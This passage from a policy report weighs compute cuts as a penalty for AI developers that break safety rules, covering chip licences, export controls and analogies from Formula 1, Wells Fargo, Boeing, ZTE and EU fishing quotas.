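Restricting electricity could be a faster way to cut compute. Under rules like the one in Texas for grid emergencies, a grid operator can make a data centre use less power at short notice. But a power cut would affect every tenant in the building. The new law may also make this method less effective over time. *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects* (Neenan, 2026) reports that new data centres must plan either to pay for the extra electricity demand they cause or to build their own supply, and a grid operator has less control over a site with its own power plant.

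### Chips that need permission to keep working

All of these methods depend on someone taking action against the offender. With an expiring licence, a chip would instead stop working unless someone renewed its permission. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, called a guarantee processor. This processor would sit between the AI chip and the outside world and could monitor everything going in and out.

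The guarantee processor could block the AI chip unless the owner installed an official update at regular intervals, such as every three months. It could also require an unexpired licence for particular kinds of computation, such as training above a certain size. If someone opened the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could also blow many tiny fuses to ruin the chip.

Ansari describes another design by Petrie that shows how a licence might work:

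1. The chip generates a random number, which its owner sends to the licensing authority.
2. The authority signs a licence for that number with a secret key.
3. The chip checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits. Each request uses a fresh number, so an old licence won't work.
4. The licence tops up a usage allowance, which falls with every computation. When it reaches zero, the circuits produce errors and the chip becomes useless.

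A regulator could then impose a 30% cut by issuing 30% less allowance, regardless of who owned the chips or where they were. In another version, which Ansari takes from the research organisation RAND, a chip whose licence expires slows to 1% of its normal speed.

In Petrie's design, about 10,000 small security blocks on each chip would do this checking. Each would have fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use at most 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. Ansari thinks this transistor allowance looks tight once designers add protection against physical attacks. But a domestic penalty needs less protection than a treaty between hostile states. A government could take chips apart in a laboratory, whereas Ansari argues that commercial companies would mostly look for weaknesses in the software or the licence checks, which existing security techniques can in principle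 deal with.

| Method | Who would act | Ansari's rating | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on chips | Government and chipmakers | Currently deployable | Installed and smuggled chips |
| Cutting off cloud accounts | Cloud companies | Currently deployable | Chips the developer owns, foreign landlords |
| On-site inspection | Inspectors | Currently deployable | Undeclared sites, activity between visits |
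| Software checks on chip location | Chipmakers | Near-term | What the chips are computing |
| Off-switches and expiring licences in chips | Licensing authority | Requires research and development | Chips made before the change |

The ratings reflect one researcher's reading of published work. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a later paper that uses the same scale, equates "near-term" with roughly two to three years and "requires research and development" with five to ten. For licences built into chips, the earlier paper relies on an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that they would take another four years to become widespread enough. If work began in January 2027, they would reach that point between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

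Frontier developers might replace their chips sooner than that. If every new chip had a licence mechanism, a company whose compute grew as fast as Anthropic's did in 2025 would have 82% of its compute on such chips after a year. Switching them all off would still leave the company with all the compute it had a year earlier.

The same mechanism would give whoever issues the licences power over every developer. A technical failure at the authority could halt careful companies' chips along with the offender's. Ansari also expects other countries to reject a system that lets one state switch off their chips, which is why the taxonomy calls remote disablement politically "speculative". Petrie and colleagues suggest that several states could approve the rules jointly.

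### What leaks through export controls

US controls on chip sales to China are the best evidence on how well governments can keep compute from particular companies. Since October 2022, American companies have typically needed a licence to sell advanced AI chips there. Smuggling is hard to measure because successful cases stay hidden. Ansari quotes Belfield as saying that most assessments find some diversion of chips but consider it relatively small. Belfield wrote this before the largest known investigation became public.

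That investigation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company with facilities in Malaysia. The US Commerce Department began looking into it in 2024 after noticing signs that chips were being diverted, and asked Nvidia for its sales records. Officials later inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation that began in 2025, and Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list by June of that year, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). In November 2026 the two departments were still referring to criminal conduct that "may have occurred". Megaspeed says its business is lawful.

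Nvidia therefore stopped supplying Megaspeed long before any court ruled on the case, but perhaps as much as 18 months after officials became suspicious. In that time, a frontier developer's compute could double three times.

Chinese companies obtained much of their compute legally. They rented chips abroad, and Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from selling less advanced chips to the region in the three months to October 2026. In January 2026 the government also stopped presuming it would refuse licences for certain better chips and began deciding case by case. A regulator that looked only for smuggling would have missed most of these routes.

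The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November, covers rented chips. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know the data centre will give companies headquartered in China and certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), and applies to each data centre or to a group of data centres that share computing power. The rule also covers chips already in place if their owner later rents them to such a company.

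Data centres that already served these customers have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions", which are themselves a resource-based penalty. Exporters must also keep records of how data centres check their customers, and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. A regulator could use the same approach to make foreign cloud companies respect a compute cut against an American developer, if it counted the developer's total use across all providers instead of its use at each site.

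The legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the bureau had previously advised that selling computing capacity fell outside its rules, and had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access. The bureau now maintains that such rentals have been illegal since 2023, but a court may not accept that. NPR reports that the administration had resisted new regulation until a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive. A domestic regulator would avoid much of this trouble if its founding law explicitly allowed it to limit rented compute.

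The Chip Security Act would address smuggling more directly by requiring a way to check where exported chips are. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to add the Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress still has to pass. The version that a House committee approved in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement.

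The methods under consideration include inspections, company declarations and signals from the chips. In the last method, a trusted server sends a chip a challenge and times its reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within a thousandth of a second must be within about 150 kilometres of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough and that the system would cost less than $1 million over several years.

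Nvidia's trade association called chip-tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia's representatives privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). On 30 November Nvidia said it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can track its chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the bill allows for "periodic" inspections, which may give owners time to move chips back before the inspectors arrive. The objection is sound, although Rehman has no legal training, and it also applies to inspections of a compute cut.

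Location tracking would do little to enforce a domestic cut, because an offender's chips could keep running without being moved. Leakage should still be smaller than under export controls, because an American developer has auditors, employees who might report it and executives who could go to prison, while a Chinese buyer is beyond the reach of American courts.

Some leakage would remain, and the regulator could allow for it by ordering a larger cut. If a fraction $\ell$ of the removed compute comes back through other suppliers, a cut of $c$ has the effect of a cut of $c(1-\ell)$. In the race example with a 50% speed advantage, an offender had to lose 56% of its research compute. If a quarter of the removed compute came back, the regulator would have to cut 75% to produce the same loss.

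### How a cut wears off

If a regulator ordered a 50% cut against a developer with Anthropic's estimated compute at the end of 2025, the developer would drop from 1.19 million H100-equivalents to 595,000. If its compute then grew at its old rate, it would double, returning to its original level, in less than five months.

Whether the penalty has worn off by then depends on its purpose. If the regulator wanted to keep the developer below the compute needed for some dangerous model, it has bought 4.8 months. If it wanted to put the developer behind in the race, the penalty is still working, since careful rivals growing at the same rate have doubled too. In general, a cut of $c$ sets a developer back by

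$$T \log_2 \frac{1}{1-c},$$

where $T$ is the time its compute takes to double. With $T$ at 4.8 months, a 10% cut costs the developer 22 days of growth.

This assumes that the offender keeps growing at the same percentage rate from a smaller base. The wording of the order could produce quite different results:

| What the order requires | Share of planned compute at first | After 4.8 months | After 9.6 months | After a year |
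|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give up 595,000 chips, then add compute as planned | 50% | 75% | 88% | 91% |
| Stay at half of planned compute | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Never exceed 595,000 chips | 50% | 25% | 13% | 9% |

Under the first order, the developer would be only 19 days behind its plan after a year. Under the third, a 50% cut would be close to a shutdown. Anthropic's growth in 2025 may have been exceptional, and the estimates of it are rough. But even if compute doubled only every nine months, the developer would have 80% of its planned compute after a year under the first order and 20% under the third.

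A regulator that wants a steady penalty should therefore set it as a share of a total that changes over time. The US government took a similar approach in January 2026, when it allowed licensed chip sales to China on condition that shipments of a product there did not exceed 50% of shipments to American customers, according to the Federal Register. The offender's own plans would make a poor baseline, because a company that expected a penalty could inflate them. The average compute of its competitors would be harder to manipulate, though the regulator would need reliable figures for all of them.

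Better chips can also weaken a compute cut if the order limits power, spending or the number of chips. Newer chips can provide more computing power for the same amount of each. A site with 100 megawatts for its computers can hold about 69,000 H100s, or newer chips with the computing power of 121,000. If a regulator halved the site's power and the developer switched from H100s to the newer chips, its computing power would fall by only 12%, to the equivalent of 60,500 H100s. The November export rule avoids this problem by measuring computing power directly.

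A limit on computing power weakens over time, because developers keep finding algorithms that get the same results from fewer calculations. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) expect this progress to make any fixed threshold out of date. They suggest that an expert panel revise the limit regularly, tightening it whenever a new model matches an older one's performance with less compute. As an invented example, if better methods halved the compute needed for a given result each year, a developer cut to half its compute could do as much after a year as it could before the cut. It would still be behind its rivals, who would gain as much from any method that became public. But a developer short of chips has more reason than its rivals to look for such methods, and it can keep using the ones it finds after the penalty ends.

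## How have similar penalties worked in other industries?

No regulator has yet cut an AI developer's compute for a safety breach, so the closest evidence comes from organisations that lost other resources, such as testing time, room to grow, parts or fishing rights. The bank Wells Fargo, the aircraft maker Boeing and the Chinese telecoms company ZTE all made changes that their regulators demanded, though Wells Fargo took more than seven years. There is much less evidence that seeing these penalties made other organisations behave better.

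### A compute cut in Formula 1

Formula 1 teams develop their cars by testing scale models in wind tunnels and simulating airflow on computers. The FIA, which governs the sport, rations both and gives the least to the best team. Under the scale in force since 2022, the champions get 70% of a baseline and the last of the ten teams gets 115%, according to The Race's *What Red Bull aero testing penalty really is, and how it’ll hurt*. Since 2021 the FIA has also limited what a team may spend in a year, originally to $145 million for a 21-race season, excluding costs such as the drivers' salaries (Leigh, 2023, *Examining Formula One’s cost cap*). Teams file accounts and FIA staff check them.

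The Formula 1 team Red Bull reported costs of £114.3 million for 2021, under its limit of £118 million. The FIA's staff found that it had wrongly excluded or adjusted £5.6 million across 13 items, including catering, travel and apprenticeship levies. That put Red Bull £1.86 million over the limit, or 1.6%. If the team had treated one tax credit correctly, the excess would have been 0.37%. The FIA's *RBR Public Summary ABA / Article 6.32* (2022) records no evidence of bad faith. In October 2022 Red Bull accepted a fine of $7 million, roughly three times the overspend, and a 10% cut in its testing allowance for 12 months.

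The penalty cut Red Bull's testing allowance from 70% of the baseline to 63%. In each testing period of about eight weeks, it could make 202 wind-tunnel runs instead of 224 and simulate 1,260 items instead of 1,400. Ferrari, its closest rival, would have had 7% more wind-tunnel runs than Red Bull anyway, and the penalty raised the difference to 19%. Because the FIA sets the baseline, Red Bull could not offset the cut by growing, as an AI developer might. The cut ended after a year, and Red Bull did not have to meet any conditions for its release.

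Red Bull won 21 of the 22 races in 2023 and both championships. GPFans reported that Adrian Newey, its chief designer, had said before the season that less testing meant trying fewer ideas, but that this would matter little if the team always picked the right ones. In June 2023, RaceFans' *Red Bull’s testing restriction will “massively affect” 2024 car development* reported that Pierre Wache, the team's technical director, expected a much larger effect on the following year's car. Red Bull did decline in 2024, winning seven of the first ten races but only two of the remaining 14. It finished third in the teams' championship, although its driver Max Verstappen kept his title.

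Any damage to the 2024 car from a year of restricted testing should have been visible from the first race, but the car was at its strongest then. A delayed effect is therefore possible but doesn't fit the timing well. McLaren, which won the teams' title, had a much larger testing allowance than Red Bull under the ordinary scale, and Newey announced in May 2024 that he was leaving. The results are compatible with the square-root estimate that a 10% compute cut slows research by about 5%, too little to overturn a large lead.

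The penalty also came too late to affect the season in which Red Bull had overspent. Verstappen won the 2021 drivers' title in the final race, and the FIA's agreement with the team ten months later left that result unchanged. The rules allowed sanctions up to exclusion from the championship. A team that expected a 10% cut a year later might decide that a title was worth the penalty.

### Wells Fargo's frozen balance sheet

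Between 2002 and 2016, Wells Fargo staff who had to meet very high sales targets opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for. More scandals surfaced in its mortgage and car-loan businesses. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its total assets at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion. The Federal Reserve's *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018) said that the bank could still take deposits and make loans, but that the limit would stay until it had sufficiently improved its governance and risk management.

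Total assets are easy to check because banks already report them, but the condition for lifting the cap was much vaguer. American Banker's *Wells Fargo's asset cap is turning 5* reports that, on the night of the order, the bank's chief executive said it might satisfy the Federal Reserve by the end of that September. The bank later moved the date to 2019, then stopped giving one. Details of its progress were confidential, so investors and rival banks could not tell what it still had to do. Levitt's *Wells Fargo executives plot life after $36 billion punishment* reports that the bank and the Federal Reserve took months just to agree on what it meant to "adopt and implement" a reform.

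The Federal Reserve (2025) lifted Wells Fargo's asset cap in June 2025, after an outside review and its own assessment. It ended the rest of the order in March 2026, after the bank completed a second outside review showing that the reforms worked.

Levitt estimates that Wells Fargo missed about $36 billion in profit over seven years. The figure assumes that its balance sheet would otherwise have grown in line with those of its main competitors, a generous assumption for a bank that had just lost many people's trust. Other evidence also points to a large loss. Rivals' assets grew by 18.5% to 141.8% while Wells Fargo's barely moved, according to *Wells Fargo’s seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead*. Muccigrosso (2025), in *What’s next for Wells Fargo as asset cap penalty ends*, cites a study co-written by the finance professor Siddharth Vij, which found that the cap cost Wells Fargo 2.2%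 of all US bank deposits.

Many of those deposits went to regional banks. A compute cut would similarly send some of an offender's customers to its rivals, which may be no more careful.

Unlike a fine, the cap gave Wells Fargo a continuing reason to reform. The bank spent $2 billion to $2.5 billion a year resolving its regulatory problems, according to The Daily Upside, while Levitt's estimate of missed profit comes to about $5 billion a year. Ending the cap was therefore worth more than the repairs cost. Thousands of new employees searched the bank's procedures for faults. In one branch, a manager had opened a closet and found a heap of unprocessed customer deposit bags.

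Still, the cap was only one of several pressures. Other regulators had their own orders against the bank, and Charlie Scharf, who became chief executive in 2019, made the repairs a priority. Progress was uneven. In 2021 regulators fined Wells Fargo $250 million for continuing problems in its mortgage business, and in 2022 it settled with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau for $3.7 billion. The bureau's director complained that new products and growth plans had delayed reform. In June 2025 House Financial Services Committee Democrats sent the Federal Reserve a list of further penalties, including a $35 million fine for failing to act in investment clients' best interest. Some of these cases may concern old conduct, so they don't prove that the cap failed, but the bank was clearly not reformed for much of the time it was under the cap.

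An earlier, narrower penalty worked far more quickly. In 2016 Wells Fargo twice failed to produce an acceptable "living will", a plan for winding the bank down in a crisis. Regulators barred it from certain acquisitions and from setting up international units. The bank submitted a better plan within months, and regulators approved it and lifted the restrictions. Writing one document is much easier than reforming a company of more than 200,000 people, but it also helped that the bank knew exactly what it had to submit.

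The cap also caused trouble for people who had done nothing wrong. When the government launched emergency loans for small businesses in 2020, Wells Fargo calculated that it could arrange only $10 billion before it hit the cap. The Federal Reserve loosened the cap for these loans, but by the time the programme's first $349 billion ran out, the bank had arranged only about $120 million.

### Boeing's production limit

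On 5 January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX in flight. Investigators found that the bolts meant to hold it in place were missing. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, grounded 171 aircraft the next day. On 24 January the FAA (2024) announced that it would not allow Boeing to expand production of the MAX, and it held output to 38 aircraft a month. AJOT reported that the FAA also stopped work on a planned assembly line.

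A monthly count of aircraft is very easy for a regulator to check. The FAA would lift the production limit only once it was satisfied that Boeing had fixed its quality problems. In February it told the company to write a comprehensive plan, which also had to respond to the findings of a special audit, according to the FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024).

The FAA loosened the limit in steps. After inspectors reviewed the production lines, it let Boeing build 42 aircraft a month from October 2025 (Fortune, 2025). After another review, it supported a rise to 47 in May 2026, according to AviationPros. It also restored part of Boeing's right to issue airworthiness certificates, which confirm that an aircraft is safe to fly. Boeing and the agency would issue them in alternate weeks (FAA, 2025). Steps like these let a company earn back some of what it has lost without fixing everything,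 which Wells Fargo could not do.

Production seems to have improved. Chief executive Kelly Ortberg said in October 2026 that rework in final assembly (jobs that staff have to redo) had improved by 40% since the start of 2025, though that is Boeing's own figure. He also admitted that Boeing was taking longer than expected to show it could reliably build 47 planes a month, and now aimed to do so in 2027, according to CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027* (2026).

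It is hard to credit the limit with much of the improvement, because for the first year Boeing could not reach it. Boeing had been trying to stabilise production at 38 aircraft a month even before the accident. In 2024, investigations and a strike kept production well below the limit. A limit that a company cannot reach costs it nothing at the time, although it may change its plans. Boeing also had other reasons to improve, including the accident, the audit, a new chief executive and airlines waiting for aircraft.

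The limit was also more a preventive restriction than a penalty. The FAA capped production because a factory that already made serious mistakes would probably make more if it sped up. An AI regulator could use the same reasoning to stop a developer from training a larger model until it had shown that it could properly test its existing ones.

### ZTE and the loss of American parts

ZTE, then China's second-largest maker of telecoms equipment, shipped American technology to Iran for years in breach of the US embargo. In March 2017 it agreed to pay penalties of up to $1.19 billion. The settlement included a suspended ban on buying American goods, which the Commerce Department could activate if ZTE violated the agreement.

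After ZTE falsely told officials that it had disciplined numerous employees or would do so, the Commerce Department activated a ban on American sales to the company on 15 April 2018 (Commerce Department, 2018). American companies supplied an estimated 25% to 30% of the components in ZTE's products, including Qualcomm's chips for its phones, according to JD Supra. The ban covered even ordinary off-the-shelf parts and software. Because every sale was illegal, officials did not have to measure how much ZTE bought. The ban threatened to put ZTE out of business (*ZTE Export Privileges to Be Reinstated Under Terms of New Settlement Agreement*, 2018).

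ZTE agreed to new terms in June. An order from the Bureau of Industry and Security required it to pay $1 billion within 60 days and put another $400 million in escrow to guarantee its future behaviour. ZTE had already paid $892 million under the first settlement (Crowell & Moring, 2018). It also replaced its entire board and senior leadership and accepted a compliance team, chosen by the US government, for ten years. The department suspended the ban again, also for ten years, but could reimpose it. In July, it let ZTE resume buying American goods, just under three months after stopping it.

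Neither a fine of hundreds of millions of dollars nor the explicit, potentially fatal threat of a suspended ban stopped ZTE from lying about its staff. The company changed its leadership only after the department imposed the ban. ZTE may have doubted that the government would do so, or that anyone would check what it said about a few dozen employees. The case is therefore poor evidence that the threat of losing a vital resource deters companies, but good evidence that actually losing one can force a company to change its leaders quickly.

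Politics may also explain the speed. The settlement followed a tweet in which President Trump told the Commerce Department to get ZTE running again, according to *Commerce Lifts Ban on ZTE*. The government can also demand a new board and verify the change within weeks, though a new board doesn't prove that the company now obeys the law.

### Fishing quotas that shrink after overfishing

The EU divides the permitted catch of many fish stocks among its member states each year. If a state catches more than its quota, the European Commission reduces its later quotas. For each stock in each area of sea, the Commission compares the state's total catch with its permitted landings, which are its quota after any swaps with other states. It adds any deductions still owed from earlier years, as a 2023 Commission regulation shows, and ignores excesses of less than a tonne. No official has to decide whether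 the state was careless, and a state regains its full quota by staying within the reduced one.

The Commission multiplies the excess by a factor that rises with the size of the breach. The scale in the EU's 2009 control regulation appears below, along with the further factor of 1.5 for aggravated cases, such as repeated overfishing or overfishing a stock under a multi-year plan. On the basic scale, excesses of up to 100 tonnes have a factor of 1.0.

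| Excess, as a share of permitted landings | Basic factor | Factor in aggravated cases | Chance of detection at which overfishing stops paying (basic / aggravated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5% | 1.0 | 1.5 | 100% / 67% |
| 5–10% | 1.1 | 1.65 | 91% / 61% |
| 10–20% | 1.2 | 1.8 | 83% / 56% |
| 20–40% | 1.4 | 2.1 | 71% / 48% |
| 40–50% | 1.8 | 2.7 | 56% / 37% |
| Over 50% | 2.0 | 3.0 | 50% / 33% |

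The last column is an illustration based on Becker's formula. A state that overfishes by one tonne gains that tonne and loses, on average, a number of tonnes equal to the factor times the chance of detection. If the factor is 1.0, even certain detection only takes back what the state gained, so a small excess lets it catch fish early without a net loss. An AI regulator that took back only the compute a developer had used for an unauthorised training run would create the same incentive. The incentive would be stronger in a race, because an early advantage is worth more than the same compute a year later.

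In 2012 Spain caught more Norway lobster than its quota allowed. Because the stock was under a multi-year plan, the Commission multiplied the deduction from Spain's later quotas by 1.5. The Commission agreed to Spain's request to spread the deduction over three years because a sudden cut would have led crews to throw large numbers of lobsters back into the sea, according to a 2013 regulation by the European Commission. Deductions can last much longer. The European Commission (2017) was still accounting for deductions that Spain owed for overfishing mackerel in 2009.

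When the quota for an overfished stock is too small to cover the whole deduction, the European Commission takes the deduction from a different stock. It did this in 2021 for some deductions from Denmark, Spain, Estonia, France and the Netherlands (European Commission, 2021). A later Commission regulation lists Denmark, Spain and the Netherlands again, along with Poland and Portugal, for deductions from 2024 quotas.

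States have kept overfishing some of their quotas even though the penalty is almost automatic. Catches might still have been higher without the deductions. Weather, changing fish populations and how generous the quota is also affect whether a state exceeds it. The Commission can count only the fish it knows about, so fewer recorded breaches could mean either less overfishing or more false reporting. The penalty also reduces the state's quota, so the crews who lose fish the next year may not be the ones who took too many.

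### Did other organisations take notice?

Wells Fargo's rivals came to fear the asset cap only after several years. At first, more stock analysts raised their ratings of Wells Fargo than lowered them. In October 2024 an analyst asked Citigroup's chief executive, Jane Fraser, whether her bank was under a secret cap, and she gave a vague answer. Citigroup's shares fell 5% before she clarified that it was not. So shareholders had come to regard a cap as very expensive, which gives managers a reason to avoid one. But the fall in Citigroup's share price doesn't show whether it or any other bank spent more on its controls as a result.

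TD Bank's record is evidence against the idea that the cap deterred misconduct at other banks. In October 2024 TD pleaded guilty in a money-laundering case, and the OCC (2024), the federal regulator of national banks, imposed a $450 million penalty and an asset cap on its US business. Prosecutors said the failures had lasted from 2014 to 2023, so TD had neglected its controls for more than five years while a much larger competitor was visibly unable to grow. The OCC had also publicly warned banks in a January 2023 speech by its acting head, Hsu (2023), who argued that some banks become too big to manage. He described four escalating steps that would use "the credible threat of restrictions and divestitures" to make banks fix their problems, as Orrick (2023) summarises.

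TD's response to its own cap was more encouraging. American Banker's *TD has completed 'majority' of US AML remediation* reported that the bank had cut its US assets to $382 billion, under the $434 billion limit, to make room for growth in the businesses it preferred. TD planned to spend $500 million on compliance in its 2026 financial year, according to American Banker's *Strong U.S. results drive bottom line growth for TD*.

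In Formula 1, the FIA found that all ten teams kept within the spending limit in 2023, the first full season after Red Bull's penalty. That is consistent with deterrence, but Red Bull had overspent mostly because it misread new and complicated rules, which every team's accountants understood better after two years. The FIA had also fined Aston Martin $450,000 and Williams $25,000 over paperwork, according to Formula 1, and those fines helped the other teams learn how to fill in the forms.

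The remaining cases provide even less evidence about whether penalties deter other companies. The Commerce Department hoped that its ZTE settlement would set a precedent for monitoring, but a precedent would not show that smuggling fell. Boeing's only comparable rival, Airbus, answers mainly to a European regulator, so it is a poor test of whether penalising Boeing deters others. Detecting deterrence would require comparing similar companies that did and did not face the threat, and each of these industries has too few large companies for that. The best evidence therefore concerns organisations that regulators had already punished, but a government hoping to deter corner-cutting in AI mostly needs to influence companies it has not yet caught.

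### Four conditions, and how AI compares

A resource-based penalty could be easier to impose and harder to avoid if officials can count the resource, nobody can dispute the breach, the regulator is already inside the organisation, and the organisation can't easily leave the regulator's reach.

| Case | Countable resource | Clear breach | Regulator already inside | No easy way to leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
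| Red Bull | Yes: test runs and simulated items | Mostly: spending above a set figure | Partly: annual review of accounts | Yes, if it wants to race in Formula 1 |
| Wells Fargo | Yes: total assets | Partly: the fake accounts were clear, "poor risk management" was not | Yes: bank examiners | Yes |
| Boeing | Yes: aircraft a month | Partly: the missing bolts were clear, the wider faults were not | Yes: factory inspectors | Yes |
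| ZTE | Not needed for a total ban | Yes: a false statement | No, only after the settlement | Yes, in the short run |
| EU fishing states | Yes: tonnes of fish | Yes: catch above quota | Partly: states report their own catches | Yes, short of leaving the EU |
| Frontier AI developers | Yes for total compute, poorly for capability research | Only for some rules | No | Depends on the penalty |

AI looks most like these industries in having a resource that can be counted. But wind-tunnel runs and airflow simulations serve only to improve cars, so the FIA could slow Red Bull's research without affecting the team's other work. The AI equivalent would be a limit on capability research, which is much harder to isolate. A cap on a developer's total compute would be closer to Wells Fargo's asset cap, which let the bank decide which customers to turn away. The bank kept households and small customers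 and gave up corporate deposits. An AI developer with the same freedom might keep its research and give up customers.

Cases tend to end faster when the breach is clear. The FIA, the Commission and the Commerce Department could each point to a number or a false statement, and could say in advance what would end the penalty. The Federal Reserve and the FAA had to judge whether a large organisation had become competent. They could act on those judgments because banks and aircraft makers already needed their permission to operate. American AI developers mostly don't need a regulator's permission, so an order based on a disputed judgment would be much more likely to end up in court. Breaches of rules about records and reports are easier to prove, and a case against a developer that lied about having run a test would resemble the one against ZTE.

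AI differs most from banking and aviation in having no permanent regulator on site. The FAA (2026) keeps inspectors in Boeing's factories, and bank examiners work inside the largest American banks. They do not always catch problems early. Wells Fargo staff opened fake accounts for 14 years, and the FAA was itself issuing every 737 MAX's airworthiness certificate when the Alaska Airlines aircraft left the factory with bolts missing. Inspectors were more useful afterwards, because they could check whether the company had met the conditions for lifting the penalty. Without them, an AI regulator would have to either take an offender's word that it had met the conditions or keep the penalty in place while hiring people who could judge.

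How easily a developer could leave depends on what the regulator takes away. A developer could give up the EU market, but it would struggle to abandon the United States, where many of its data centres, staff, investors and customers are. Even so, a small research team could move abroad far more easily than a bank or an aircraft factory. Another difficulty is that a penalised American developer would lose ground to Chinese rivals outside the regulator's reach, however careless they were, as well as to American ones. Wells Fargo, by contrast, lost business mostly to American banks that obeyed the same regulators.

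## Could such penalties work between countries?

A country that penalises its own developers may help developers abroad take the lead. The usual answer is to make trade conditional on safety enforcement, so that countries with lax rules lose chips, customers or both. The ozone treaty and the EU's fishing rules suggest that such threats can change what governments do, at least when those governments depend on the market they would lose. Neither had to work against a country as powerful as the United States or China. A pause agreed between those two would also become harder to police the longer it lasted.

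### How development moves abroad

A penalised company's customers and some of its research might move abroad. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) warn in *International Governance of Civilian AI* that competition between countries could also lead governments to weaken their rules to favour their own companies, leaving those companies little reason beyond market pressure to be careful.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, the next closest country might need a couple of years.

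A halted leader may have longer than its lead suggests. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that advances partly through its own research, at speed $a$, and partly by copying the leader, which closes a share $\delta$ of the gap $G$ each month. If the leader stops, the follower catches up after

$$T = \frac{1}{\delta}\ln\left(1 + \frac{\delta G}{a}\right).$$

Copying slows as the gap closes, so a follower six months behind might need 12 months to catch up. Gan takes both figures from the AI Futures Project's scenario. In the model, they are consistent if copying supplies about 81% of the follower's progress at first, but nobody has measured that share.

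Domestic rules can raise global risk. In Gan's scenario, a monthly ceiling on risk reduces the chance that the leading country's developers cause a catastrophe from 75% to 65%. But if the follower keeps racing, the ceiling raises the global chance of catastrophe from 80% to 97%, because it slows the leader most when its systems are most powerful and lets a less careful follower catch up. Fixed compute shares of 5% for capability research and 25% for safety spread the delay more evenly and lower the global chance to 41%.

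### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would judge how well each country regulates civilian AI. It would work roughly like this:

1. A few states agree on minimum safety standards and set up the organisation. Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, suggest that a handful of major players would be enough to begin.
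2. Each state's own regulator licenses developers, large models and large data centres. The example thresholds are $10^{24}$ calculations for a model and 1,000 chips for a data centre.
3. The organisation checks whether each state has adequate laws and enforces them, and certifies those that do.
4. Certified states ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states.
5. They also stop exporting AI inputs, such as specialised chips, to uncertified states.
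6. A state must write both bans into its own law to be certified.

The last step addresses a common weakness of sanctions, that each country would rather leave the cost of imposing them to others. *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack, 2024) calls optional bans "basic" enforcement and compulsory ones "strong" enforcement. Strong bans apply automatically, and governments would have to cooperate to avoid enforcing them. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that this version needs more political will to launch. If one large market left, others might follow until little of the system remained.

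A simple calculation shows why large markets matter so much. Suppose trade in AI is worth $V$ a year to a country, certified states make up a share $c$ of the world market, and certified and uncertified states cannot trade AI with each other. If meeting the standards costs $k$, joining pays when $cV - k > (1-c)V$, or

$$c > \frac{1}{2} + \frac{k}{2V}.$$

If $k$ is a fifth of $V$, certified states need more than 60% of the market before others have a commercial reason to join. Beyond that point, each new member makes joining more attractive. Two rival blocs of similar size would let smaller countries pick the laxer one.

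This proposal is modelled on aviation, where a United Nations agency audits national regulators and the FAA can bar a country's airlines if that country's oversight falls short. Another precedent is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2025) explains that countries on its "grey list" have promised to fix weaknesses by agreed dates and accept extra monitoring in the meantime. Reform can be slow. Bulgaria, for example, made its promise in October 2023 and was still on FATF's *grey list* in June 2026.

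Certification has a serious weakness as a deterrent to corner-cutting, because a careful developer in an uncertified country would lose chips and customers along with the careless ones. The bans alone would not reward developers for being careful. They would have to push the government into regulating, and the deterrent would be only as strong as that government's own penalties. The proposal also excludes military AI, so a state could move a risky project into its defence ministry.

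Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would use only the export side of this scheme. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that shared export controls are hard to protect against a member that later breaks the agreement. That member would keep every chip it had already imported.

### A treaty against large training runs

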